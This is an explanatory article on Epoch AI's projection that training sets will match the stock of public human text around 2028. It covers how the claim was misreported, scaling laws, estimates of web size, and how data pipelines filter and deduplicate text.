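# Will frontier AI models be trained on the entire public internet by 2028?

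## What the 2028 projection says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people have put on the public internet. The supply of that text is finite, and training datasets have grown very fast. In June 2024 the research group Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which projected that if trends continued, language models would make full use of the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The paper gave that interval a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2028.

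The accompanying paper, which Villalobos and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later rewrote, is worded more carefully. They expected developers to train models on "datasets roughly equal in size to the available stock of public human text". This is a claim about size, based on a projection in which the largest training sets grow rapidly, the stock of text barely grows, and the two become equal around 2028. The stock is estimated at 300 to 400 trillion tokens (word fragments), after excluding text too poor to train on and adjusting upward because models can train on the rest more than once. The projection also concerns the training set of a single model, not all the text used across the industry.

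### How the claim changed in the retelling

In a December 2024 feature in Nature, Nicola Jones first paraphrased the projection fairly, writing that by around 2028 the typical training set would be as large as the estimated stock of public online text. In the next sentence, Jones restated this as AI being likely to "run out of training data in about four years' time". This left out the range of 2026 to 2032 and the distinction between matching a stock in size and using it up. According to the caption on the article's chart, developers would match the amount of text available on the internet by 2028. Yet Jones also reported Villalobos's estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet, nearly eight times the level at which Epoch AI's lines cross.

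The Economist's headline *AI Firms Will Soon Exhaust Most of the Internet's Data* (2024) widened the subject from text to data, which also includes video and images. In the article itself, which was more sober, The Economist explained that AI labs "do not simply train their models on the entire internet"; they filter the text and choose the order in which to train on it.

Other outlets used an earlier date in their headlines. The Associated Press story by O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, gave the full range in its second sentence, but its headline gave only the early end, 2026. Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet’s written knowledge by 2026* strayed furthest from the projection, because it gave the edge of an 80% interval as the date and said that "all" written knowledge could be consumed.

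The shorthand has since appeared in research papers. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) refers to the "exhaustion of public text data by 2028", or by 2026 if developers reuse data too heavily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* kept the range and the condition ("under certain assumptions") but called the result a depletion date.

Epoch AI is partly responsible for this. Villalobos and colleagues wrote of a "median exhaustion year", and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* page had a heading about when the largest training runs would "use all public human-generated text". The metaphor is a poor one in any case. Unlike gold that has been mined, a web page is still there for the next developer after a model has been trained on it. Developers run short of *new* text when a model needs more than the last one did.

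### Tokens, pretraining and the demand for text

Language models read text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words. The 2028 projection is about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training and the one that uses text in bulk. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token a little more probable. This happens trillions of times. Developers then refine the model on a smaller amount of more specialised material.

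A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Until 2022, most developers put it into bigger models, following earlier research that recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. As a result, models of very different sizes were trained on about the same amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

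Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a bad bargain. They trained more than 400 models, varying both size and amount of text, and modelled the final prediction error, or loss, as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model and the last is the penalty for having read too little. Computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so for a fixed budget a larger *N* means a smaller *D*. Hoffmann and colleagues found the best balance in three different ways, and each time the answer was that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion. A hundred times more computation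 calls for about ten times more parameters and ten times more text.

They tested the result by training a model called Chinchilla on the same computing budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ratio as a calibration against real training runs, since it does not follow directly from the fitted equation.

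The equation also shows why a finite stock of text would matter. If *D* stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, and a bigger model can reduce only the middle one. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with a training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model alone could still deliver gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in computation under normal scaling, after which these gains would level off.

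In practice developers have gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. The rule counts only the cost of training, and a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every answer. A smaller model that has read more text is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training "too long". This is overtraining. Meta's Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI lists as 214 tokens per parameter. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that among models with downloadable weights the ratio had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, and that recent ones used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. (For models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only those.)

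Overtraining brings the projected date forward. With computation held fixed, raising the ratio of text to parameters fivefold takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five), and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would move the date about a year earlier. Shen and colleagues and O'Brien described overtraining as training on the same data repeatedly. Repetition is a different practice and has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes a given stock of text last longer.

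*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) points out that the 20-token rule assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, even though computation is growing faster than good data. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to how much text developers will want while text is plentiful, but a weaker one close to 2028, when, according to the projection, text will be scarce.

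### Three readings

The claim that AI will have trained on the whole internet by 2028 could mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

- *The strict reading:* a developer has trained some model on every publicly reachable page of text.
- *The usable-text reading:* a developer has trained some model on all the public text worth keeping, once duplicates and useless pages are gone.
- *The quantity reading:* some model's training data is as large as the effective stock, meaning the usable text multiplied by the gain from repeating it. What the data consists of does not matter.

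Epoch AI projected the quantity. Most of the headlines suggest the strict reading, or something close to it.

These readings can give different answers for the same training set. Suppose the public web has 1,000 pages, of which 200 are worth training on, and rereading those 200 is worth as much to a model as 600 fresh pages. The effective stock is then 600 pages. A developer collects 100 of the good pages, licenses 200 pages from private archives and has an existing model write another 300. The training set now holds 600 pages, which equals the effective stock, so the quantity reading is true. The strict and usable-text readings are both false, because the developer has used only a tenth of the public pages and half of the good ones.

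The reverse can also happen. If a second developer trains once on all 200 good pages and nothing else, the usable-text reading is true, but the training set is a third the size of the effective stock.

The second case shows an inconsistency in Epoch AI's definitions. Villalobos and colleagues measure a dataset by its distinct tokens, and warn readers not to confuse this with the number of tokens a model sees in training, which includes repeats. But they enlarge their estimate of the stock to allow for repetition. If the second developer reread the 200 good pages until rereading stopped helping, the effective stock would be fully used and the dataset would still measure 200 pages. The comparison is fair only if the dataset is adjusted for repetition in the same way as the stock.

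The readings also differ in how well outsiders can check them. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets behind several of their most resource-intensive models. Researchers can independently estimate the computation used in a training run and guess the size of the training set from that, but they can't use it to determine which pages the model was trained on.

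### The argument in premises

Put as an argument for the usable-text reading, the case for 2028 runs as follows. The figures are those of Villalobos and colleagues.

1. The stock of public human text is finite and grows slowly, by between 0% and 10% a year.
2. A known share of it is usable: 10% to 40% of web text, after removal of duplicates.
3. Repetition stretches the usable text by a known factor, five at the most.
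4. Training sets keep growing at the past rate, about 2.4 times a year.
5. Developers may collect and use the text.
6. Developers still want it.
7. Therefore, around 2028, some developer will train a model on all the usable public text.

Premises 1 to 4 correspond to quantities in Epoch AI's model, and they are enough for the quantity reading. Those quantities are only roughly known, and the range for the usable share alone spans a factor of four. The model has no variables for premises 5 and 6. It adjusts the stock of text for quality and repetition but doesn't subtract pages whose owners refuse to let AI companies have them. It also treats growth in training sets as growth in demand for this kind of text, though a developer could meet part of that demand from other sources, as in the example above. Inferring from the size of a training set that it contains the public web requires both premises.

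No version of the argument supports the strict reading. Premise 2 is that developers discard between 60% and 90% of the web text left after duplicates are removed. If Epoch AI is right about that, developers have good reason never to train a model on every public page.

### What Epoch AI expected to happen next

Villalobos and colleagues argued that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", but they thought developers would probably adopt other sources of data in time to keep scaling. They identified three promising directions: text generated by models, learning from other kinds of data such as images, and techniques that get more out of each token. They were optimistic partly because they expected leading labs, which were spending far more on computation than on data, to shift money towards data as it became the scarcer of the two.

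Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck here", because developers short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently. Villalobos told Live Science to expect relative stagnation if models consumed all the available data and data efficiency stopped improving, but thought it unlikely that scarcity would hold AI back dramatically. Six months later, Villalobos told Nature that probably nobody at the large AI companies was panicking.

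If this optimism is justified and good substitutes arrive before 2028, training sets can outgrow the effective stock while still leaving out much of the usable web. Headlines saying that models had used the whole internet would then be wrong, even though training sets had reached the projected size by Epoch AI's date.

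## How much text the public internet holds

The amount of text depends on what counts as the public internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it for three sets of pages, each contained in the next. The smallest is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has collected since 2008 and that supplies most open training sets. The next is the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, which is the set used in the 2028 projection. The largest is the whole web, which also includes the deep web, the pages that search engines cannot reach. The largest parts of the deep web are platforms such as Facebook that require a login.

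| Boundary | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T | 100T to 260T |
| Indexed web | 510T | 130T to 2,100T |
| Whole web | 3,100T | 1,900T to 5,200T |

These are totals of raw text, before anyone removes the pages that are useless for training. The widest is 24 times the narrowest.

### Counting Google's pages from outside

Google does not normally disclose how many pages it indexes, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number from search results, using a method that other researchers had developed a decade earlier. They first measured how common various words are in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. They then picked 100 "pivot words", spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word occurs on a fraction *f* of the pages in the reference collection and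 Google reports *n* results for it, the index should hold about

$$N = \frac{n}{f}$$

pages. A word found on one page in a thousand, with 250 million results, implies an index of 250 billion pages.

Each word yields a different estimate. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion, and 95% fell between 100 billion and 1,200 billion. Some of the variation arises because Google's result counts are themselves estimates. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) described an earlier version of the method that used 50 words and put Google's index at 34 to 35 billion pages. It warned that the reported counts "fluctuate wildly".

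Villalobos and colleagues also took their counts from Google's interface for programmers, which gives numbers about twice those on the ordinary results page. They gave this as the main reason their figure is so much higher than earlier ones. It can't be the whole reason, since halving their 250 billion still leaves 125 billion, several times the 2013 figure.

Testimony in the US antitrust case against Google provides a better check. Lawyers cross-examining Pandu Nayak, the company's vice president of search, brought out a figure of "about 400 billion documents" for its index in 2020, according to Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?*, an article on a search-marketing site. Nayak added that the index had been smaller for a time and that he did not know of any specific change in its size since 2020. The figure is 1.6 times the pivot-word median and well inside the range. It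 probably includes more than web pages, because Google also indexes books, patents and PDFs.

Later court filings have been less helpful. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, said in an affidavit that only a fraction of the pages Google crawls enter its index (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026).

### From pages to tokens

To turn pages into tokens, Villalobos and colleagues needed the length of an average page. In Common Crawl, the plain text on a page grew from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and they settled on 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes, with a range of 2 to 5 depending on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The central figures give

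$$\frac{250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \approx 440\text{T tokens}$$

or about 1,750 tokens a page. With Nayak's 400 billion documents the answer would be 700T.

Villalobos and colleagues calculated the published median of 510T by simulation rather than by multiplying the three rounded central figures. They represented each input by a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), drew values at random many times, and took the median of the results. The median of a product of independent log-normal quantities is the product of their medians, so random drawing does not by itself raise the result. The medians used in the simulation must therefore have differed a little from the rounded figures.

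The ranges may explain why the result is 510T rather than 440T. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. A range of 2 to 5 bytes per token has a median of 3.2 rather than 4, and using 3.2 would raise 440T to about 550T. A range of 100 to 1,200 billion pages has a median near 350 billion, and using that as well would give about 770T. The 510T result suggests a compromise between the central figures and the ranges. The difference between 440T and 510T is small compared with the uncertainty, since the top of the 95% range is 16 times the bottom, mostly because of the page count.

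It is less clear whether the 510T includes duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues call it the raw stock. In a later report on whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI described about 500T tokens as what remains "after deduplication", but the report's introduction gives the same quantity as 500T *words*, which would be about 600T tokens. If 510T is the raw stock, removing duplicates would reduce it even before any filtering for quality.

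### What Common Crawl holds now

The same multiplication gives about 130T tokens for Common Crawl, based on 75 billion unique addresses at 1,750 tokens each. Villalobos and colleagues also describe the archive as containing over 250 billion pages, the same number as their estimate for Google, but that count includes repeat visits to the same address, so using it here would overstate the amount of text. *Common Crawl*, a presentation by one of the archive's engineers (Nagel, 2023), reports 240 billion captured pages but only 70 billion unique addresses.

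Common Crawl's archive is still growing, but more slowly than it used to. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reported 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. In May 2021, Common Crawl captured 2.6 billion pages, 1.28 billion of them at new addresses. At the average page length, the new addresses from August 2026 hold about 1.2T tokens. Twelve crawls like that would add around 8 billion addresses, roughly a tenth of the 75 billion.

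The fall in new addresses doesn't show that the web is running dry. Common Crawl puts the changes from month to month down to the supply of starting addresses, its policy on revisiting old pages, and technical trouble. Every crawl is a sample, and a small one by Google's standards. Gregory Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the US government in the Google case, compared the two in a trial exhibit. As Durrett (2025), in *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett*, put it, Common Crawl captured about 27 billion pages in all of 2024, whereas Google crawls billions of pages a day. (The public version of the exhibit blacks out how many billions.)

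Common Crawl does not know exactly what share of the web it has collected. Common Crawl (2026) explained that the share is hard to work out even for a single website, because the crawler revisits unchanging pages less and less often. An old page may therefore be missing from the latest crawl but still be in the archive.

### Counting what people write

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web from how much people write, rather than from the number of pages. Facebook has about three billion users, who on average write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. The researchers rounded this to 10T tokens a year, or 100T over a decade. They made similar calculations for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, and used statistics like these to estimate that people uploaded between 180T and 500T tokens of text to the internet in 2024.

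They then estimated the other years from the number of people online, assuming that the average user writes the same amount every year. The number of users depends on world population and the share of people with internet access, which follows an S-shaped curve and passed 50% in 2016. The total for all years is 3,100T, about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate.

The range of 1,900T to 5,200T looks too narrow. Its top is 2.7 times its bottom, almost the same ratio as between 500T and 180T, so nearly all the uncertainty seems to come from the estimate for 2024. That leaves little or no room for the possibility that people wrote less in earlier years, or that much of what they wrote has since disappeared. The platform figures are also uncertain. As a separate check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on the whole web by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic. Facebook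 implied 3,000T, while Reddit, the only one of the two whose posts anyone can count, implied 140T.

Villalobos and colleagues treat 3,100T tokens as an upper bound on the indexed web. The figure limits how much text people could have written, but a crawler could collect more. Nayak testified that Google comes across trillions of pages, many of them spam, and questioned whether anyone would want an index of them all. At 1,750 tokens each, fewer than two trillion pages would hold 3,100T tokens. A developer who wanted to train a model on every public page would have to include the pages that Google chooses not to index.

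### An independent tally

Soon after Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, the blog Educating Silicon published estimates of the world's text by source. It put high-quality web text at 60T to 160T tokens, far below 510T.

The estimate starts from FineWeb, a filtered set of 15T English tokens drawn from Common Crawl. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, so text of similar quality in other languages should add another 18T. The rest of the estimate is for pages that Common Crawl missed. Educating Silicon originally left these out, added them when readers objected, and called the reasoning behind the new number "extremely crude". Common Crawl certainly missed some pages, since it could hardly have covered the whole web with the roughly $4 million in funding it had received over 15 years.

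The two estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The 510T includes menus, spam and boilerplate, while the tally includes only text good enough to train on. If 10% to 40% of web text is worth keeping, as Villalobos and colleagues believe, 510T shrinks to between 51T and 204T, and the tally falls inside that range. The two also roughly agree on the raw size of Common Crawl, which Educating Silicon put at 100T or more. But neither is a very good check on the other, because both use Common Crawl to estimate what a typical page contains. The tally may also be too high as a count of distinct text, because FineWeb's makers deliberately left in many duplicates. Removing them all would cut its 15T to 3T or 4T.

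In the tally, social media and private messages are the only other sources comparable in size to the web. Every distinct book ever published would come to about 21T tokens, of which Google has scanned 4.8T. Public computer code comes to 0.78T tokens, and private code to perhaps 20T.

### Where "public" becomes doubtful

Anyone can read an ordinary web page without an account or a fee, and a crawler can copy its text. Some other kinds of text meet only part of these conditions. The amounts below are from Educating Silicon.

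| Kind of text | Who can read it | On the indexed web? | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts behind a login | Anyone with an account | Mostly not | Facebook 140T, Weibo 38T, Twitter 11T |
| Paywalled articles | Subscribers | Sometimes | Under 1T for academic papers |
| Scanned PDFs | Anyone, if posted openly | Partly | About 1.2T for all papers and patents |
| US federal court records | Anyone who pays 10 cents a page | About 1%, through a free archive | 2.7T |
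| Speech in public videos | Anyone | Not as text | YouTube 7T, TikTok 4.9T |

Posts behind a login are the most important case. People may intend their public Facebook posts for anyone to read, but Facebook shows most of them only to members. Villalobos and colleagues therefore count these posts in the whole web but not in the indexed web. They include Reddit in the indexed web because search engines can read it.

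Paywalled articles are public in the sense that anyone may buy them, and they can be on the indexed web because publishers often let search engines read them. The only figure for paywalled text covers about 180 million academic papers, both free and paywalled, which total 1T tokens. Newspapers would add more.

Scanned PDFs on open websites are public by any definition, but software has to recognise the letters in the images before a model can train on the text. According to Educating Silicon, Common Crawl misses PDF content altogether. The pivot-word method also handles PDFs poorly, because it assumes every document in Google's index is as long as an average web page, 1,750 tokens, while an academic paper is about 6,000.

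US court records are public by law. Pacer, the federal system, held over a billion documents by 2014, averaging nine pages each. At 10 cents a page, a full copy would cost around $1 billion, or about $370 per million tokens. Anyone can look up individual cases, but only a very rich buyer could afford the records in bulk.

Speech in videos becomes text only when someone transcribes it. YouTube had 14.7 billion public videos in 2024, averaging just over ten minutes each. Educating Silicon assumed that a quarter of them contain useful speech, at 140 words a minute, which gives 5.2 trillion words.

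Only the first row of the table, the three social networks, makes much difference to the total. Counting everything in it as public would add 189T tokens, equal to more than a third of the indexed web. Counting everything in the other four rows would add about 16T, or 3%. The projection therefore depends on whether "public" covers posts behind a login, while the status of court records and scanned papers barely affects it, however valuable those texts may be for training.

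### Whether the stock is growing

Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year, a range they chose by judgement because the evidence conflicts. The text on an average page grows by 2% to 4% a year, the number of internet users by about the same, and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Internet traffic was growing by 24% a year in 2016, but most traffic comes from people watching and reading, so the researchers treated 24% as an upper limit. The size of Google's index had risen and fallen for a decade without a clear trend.

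Google's index appears to have stayed the same size even though people put up new pages every day. Villalobos and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Google may be limiting the index to a size it can afford. Or the methods used to estimate the index's size may miss pages from the non-Western countries where most new internet users live.

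Nayak's testimony strongly supports the second explanation. Nayak said that Google stops adding pages to the index once the benefit no longer justifies the cost. Web pages have grown larger, and so has the information Google stores about each one, so the same storage holds fewer documents. If Google decides how large the index should be, a flat index is no evidence that the web has stopped growing. The indexed web is also an awkward measure of the public internet, since its size depends partly on Google's budget.

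Pages do vanish as well. Published estimates of link rot, the share of links that stop working in a year, run from 2% to 16%. Part of the disagreement may come from which links each study followed. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, studied survival in Common Crawl with a method that ecologists use to count animals by trapping them repeatedly. Suppose that each crawl catches a fraction *c* of the pages in existence, and that a fraction *α* of pages survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's pages that turn up again *t* crawls later is then

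$$g(t) = c\,\alpha^{t}$$

If each crawl catches half of the web's pages and 90% of pages survive from one crawl to the next, 45% of a crawl's pages will reappear in the next crawl and about 41% in the one after. Researchers can therefore estimate the survival rate from how fast this overlap falls, and the coverage from its level. When Paris and colleagues applied this method to Common Crawl's records for 2020 to 2025, counting whole domains instead of pages, no single pair of survival and coverage rates fit the data. They had to model a permanent core of well-linked sites and a changing shell of short-lived ones, so an average rate of link rot describes neither group well.

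Link rot also matters less to a developer than to a reader, because text that someone has already copied survives after the page goes offline. Common Crawl's total includes many pages that are no longer online, so it isn't strictly a subset of today's indexed web. The more serious worry is that people may be writing less in public. Educating Silicon noted, on anecdotal evidence, that public posting on Facebook had slowed a lot. If this is happening widely, assuming that each user's output stays constant will overstate future growth, even while AI-written pages keep the page count rising.

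The stock's growth rate doesn't change the projected date much. In its later report, Epoch AI used a rate of about 7% a year, which would make the stock 50% larger by 2030. After ten years, a stock growing by 20% a year would be only 2.4 times as large as one growing by 10%, and training sets have been growing by that factor every year.

### The split between languages

The public internet is also unevenly divided between languages, and researchers disagree about how unevenly. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reported English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *WWW state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of online linguistic diversity, put English at 20% of web pages.

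Estimates of how much Chinese text is online depend heavily on which part of the web is measured. OBDILCI put Chinese at 19% of all web pages, almost level with English, but at less than 3% on a list of the most visited websites. If pages in every language were equally long, 510T tokens would include about 97T tokens of Chinese using the first share and 14T using the second.

If Common Crawl overstates the share of English and the true share is 20%, Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the indexed web is, by their reckoning, too low by a factor of 2.25 at most. A correction that large would raise it to about 1,150T tokens, still within their range. But much Chinese text would remain out of reach because it is on closed platforms. By Educating Silicon's count, the social network Weibo alone holds 38T tokens before filtering, about twice as much as all the high-quality non-English text in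 Common Crawl.

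## How much of that text is worth training on

Most of what a web crawler collects is never used to train a language model. Crawled pages are full of menus, cookie notices, spam and copies of other pages, and a developer with limited computing power gets a better model by training on the better pages. The large AI companies mostly keep their selection methods secret, but several open projects have published theirs in detail.

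### From a crawl to a training set

One of these projects is FineWeb, the English dataset from which Educating Silicon's tally started. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To judge each processing step, the team trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on text processed with and without that step and compared their benchmark scores.

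| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, adult-site blocklist, English detection, basic quality rules | 36T |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20T |
| Further rules | 15T |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3T |

Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but it contains so many menus and other boilerplate that models trained on text extracted from the raw pages with a separate program turned out better. A small classifier then estimates each page's language. About 40% of documents passed as English, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), a later project covering the other 60%. The basic rules delete repetitive pages and pages that don't look like natural language, such as those with too many symbols for their number of words.

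To find near-duplicates among billions of pages, the team used MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a short list of fingerprints. They cut every page into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated 112 fingerprints from these, in 14 groups of eight. If two pages have a fraction *s* of their sequences in common, any one fingerprint matches with probability *s*. The program treats the pages as duplicates when all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

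$$P = 1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

Two pages that are 50% alike have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% for pages that are 75% alike, and pages that are 90% alike are almost certain to count.

Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots left only 4 trillion tokens and, to the team's surprise, hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, they found that the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths that the program had deleted, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many snapshots, so deleting everything that appears elsewhere leaves an old snapshot with mostly junk.

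The additional rules are meant to filter out pages that aren't prose. An older rule that deletes every line without final punctuation raised scores but removed 30% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues left it out and instead dropped pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation.

In the last step, a language model, Llama 3 70B, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, and a much smaller model was trained to imitate the scores. Keeping only pages with a score of 3 or more raised results on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also discarded 91% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4T tokens, or 36% of FineWeb.

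*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a later project that was stricter about duplicates. It started with 252.6 billion captured documents, which rules and English detection reduced to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies, partly because Common Crawl revisits the same sites, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, and deleting repeated passages left about 8.1T tokens. The final training mix used about a third of the remaining documents, or one in 80 of those captured, and repeated the best of them to reach 4.5T tokens.

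Deduplication can also delete text that isn't duplicated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline built to run fast and catch as many duplicates as possible, even if some matches are false. Its designers also drop any document containing at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in a test item, to keep benchmark answers out of the training data.

### Where Epoch AI's 10% to 40% comes from

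Villalobos and colleagues needed a single estimate of the share of web text worth keeping. There is no standard measure of quality, so they defined one dataset as better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. For the estimate, they relied mainly on two experiments from 2023.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) tested the common belief that a good model needs hand-picked sources such as books and technical papers. The team filtered Common Crawl with language detection and rules, deduplicated it strictly, and avoided quality classifiers for fear of introducing biases. This left 5 trillion tokens of English text. Models trained on RefinedWeb alone outperformed models trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection.

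The second experiment, by Marion and colleagues, began with Common Crawl text that ordinary filters had cut to 20% of its original size. The researchers ranked this text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the best model was trained on half of it, or 10% of the original crawl. Adding the rest appeared no better than repeating that 10%.

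Villalobos and colleagues concluded, with 95% confidence, that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. This range is a judgement. It doesn't follow strictly from the experiments on RefinedWeb and by Marion and colleagues, which both point to a higher range if read literally. Villalobos and colleagues put RefinedWeb's loss from filtering at around 30%, while Penedo and colleagues reported that their rules removed about half of the English documents. Both figures leave more than 40%. Marion and colleagues' 10% is a share of the original crawl, including duplicates, so it would be a higher share of deduplicated text. The range fits later practice better. FineWeb's two score thresholds keep 9% and 36% of its text, and Olmo 3 used a third of its deduplicated documents.

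This range leaves 50T to 200T tokens of the indexed web, or fewer if the 510T includes duplicates. Deduplication removed about half of RefinedWeb's filtered text, and a similar loss here would leave 25T to 100T. That estimate is probably too low, because some of RefinedWeb's duplicates came from crawling the same address more than once, and a count of distinct pages already excludes those.

Because developers throw away most of the web's text, the projection can come true without anyone training a model on all of it.

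### Whether more computation makes more text usable

The share of text worth training on may grow with a developer's computing budget. Strict filters leave little text, so a developer with a very large budget has to train on it many times. At some point, a model should learn more from a mediocre new page than from another pass over a good one it has already seen.

There is some evidence that the share of web text worth training on grows with training computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pages by how closely they resembled benchmark tasks, then measured what share was best to keep at different amounts of training computation (*C*). The best share grew as *C*^0.14 in one pool of web text and as *C*^0.25 in another, so with ten times more computation it is 1.4 or 1.8 times as large. At 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), the paper's curves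 put the best share at 10% of the first pool and 30% of the second. Both pools had already been through other filters, so these shares can't directly replace Epoch AI's range.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar tests across several model sizes and amounts of training, but finds no clear trend once random variation is taken into account. It suggests that the results disagree because the other one relies on extrapolation. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) examines whether strict filtering still helps when developers have to train repeatedly on the text that is left. It can help at small budgets, but whether it helps at large ones remained speculative.

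To study training budgets that are large relative to the available text, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of various sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, in some cases for many passes, to find the best result each could give. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of the filtered versions, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five.

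Even junk text added deliberately did little harm to the larger models. Adding pages with their words in random order improved these models, given enough training. Mohri and colleagues' explanation is that a scrambled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Larger samples needed far more training before the unfiltered text outperformed the filtered text. For a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook a RefinedWeb-style selection after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. The researchers extrapolated to the 240T tokens, including duplicates, that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, and estimated that the crossover would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate for frontier training runs and 20 times the computation that Villalobos and colleagues expected a model trained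 on the full stock to use.

On this estimate, filtering will still be worthwhile in 2028. But the estimate extrapolates to 24,000 times as much text, and duplicates are much rarer in small random samples than in the whole archive.

The experiment also shows a weakness in Epoch AI's definition of quality. A developer with more text than it can use can choose pages by comparing datasets of similar size, but that comparison doesn't show whether to add the worse pages once the better ones have run out, which is the situation the projection describes. If all 510T tokens became worth using, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times as large as the range implies. At the past growth rate, and with the same gain from repetition, training sets would take another 1 to 2.6 years to reach it.

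### What the filters lose

Some of the discarded pages are good. FineWeb's language filter removed 60% of documents only because they weren't in English, and FineWeb2 recovers many of them with filters adapted to each language. The RefinedWeb paper warns that rules designed for English may delete too much in other languages, and that lists of forbidden words can easily block medical and legal pages.

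Classifiers also shift the balance of topics. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally less text about business, law, entertainment and travel than FineWeb, and models trained on it are worse at predicting posts on Reddit and Twitter.

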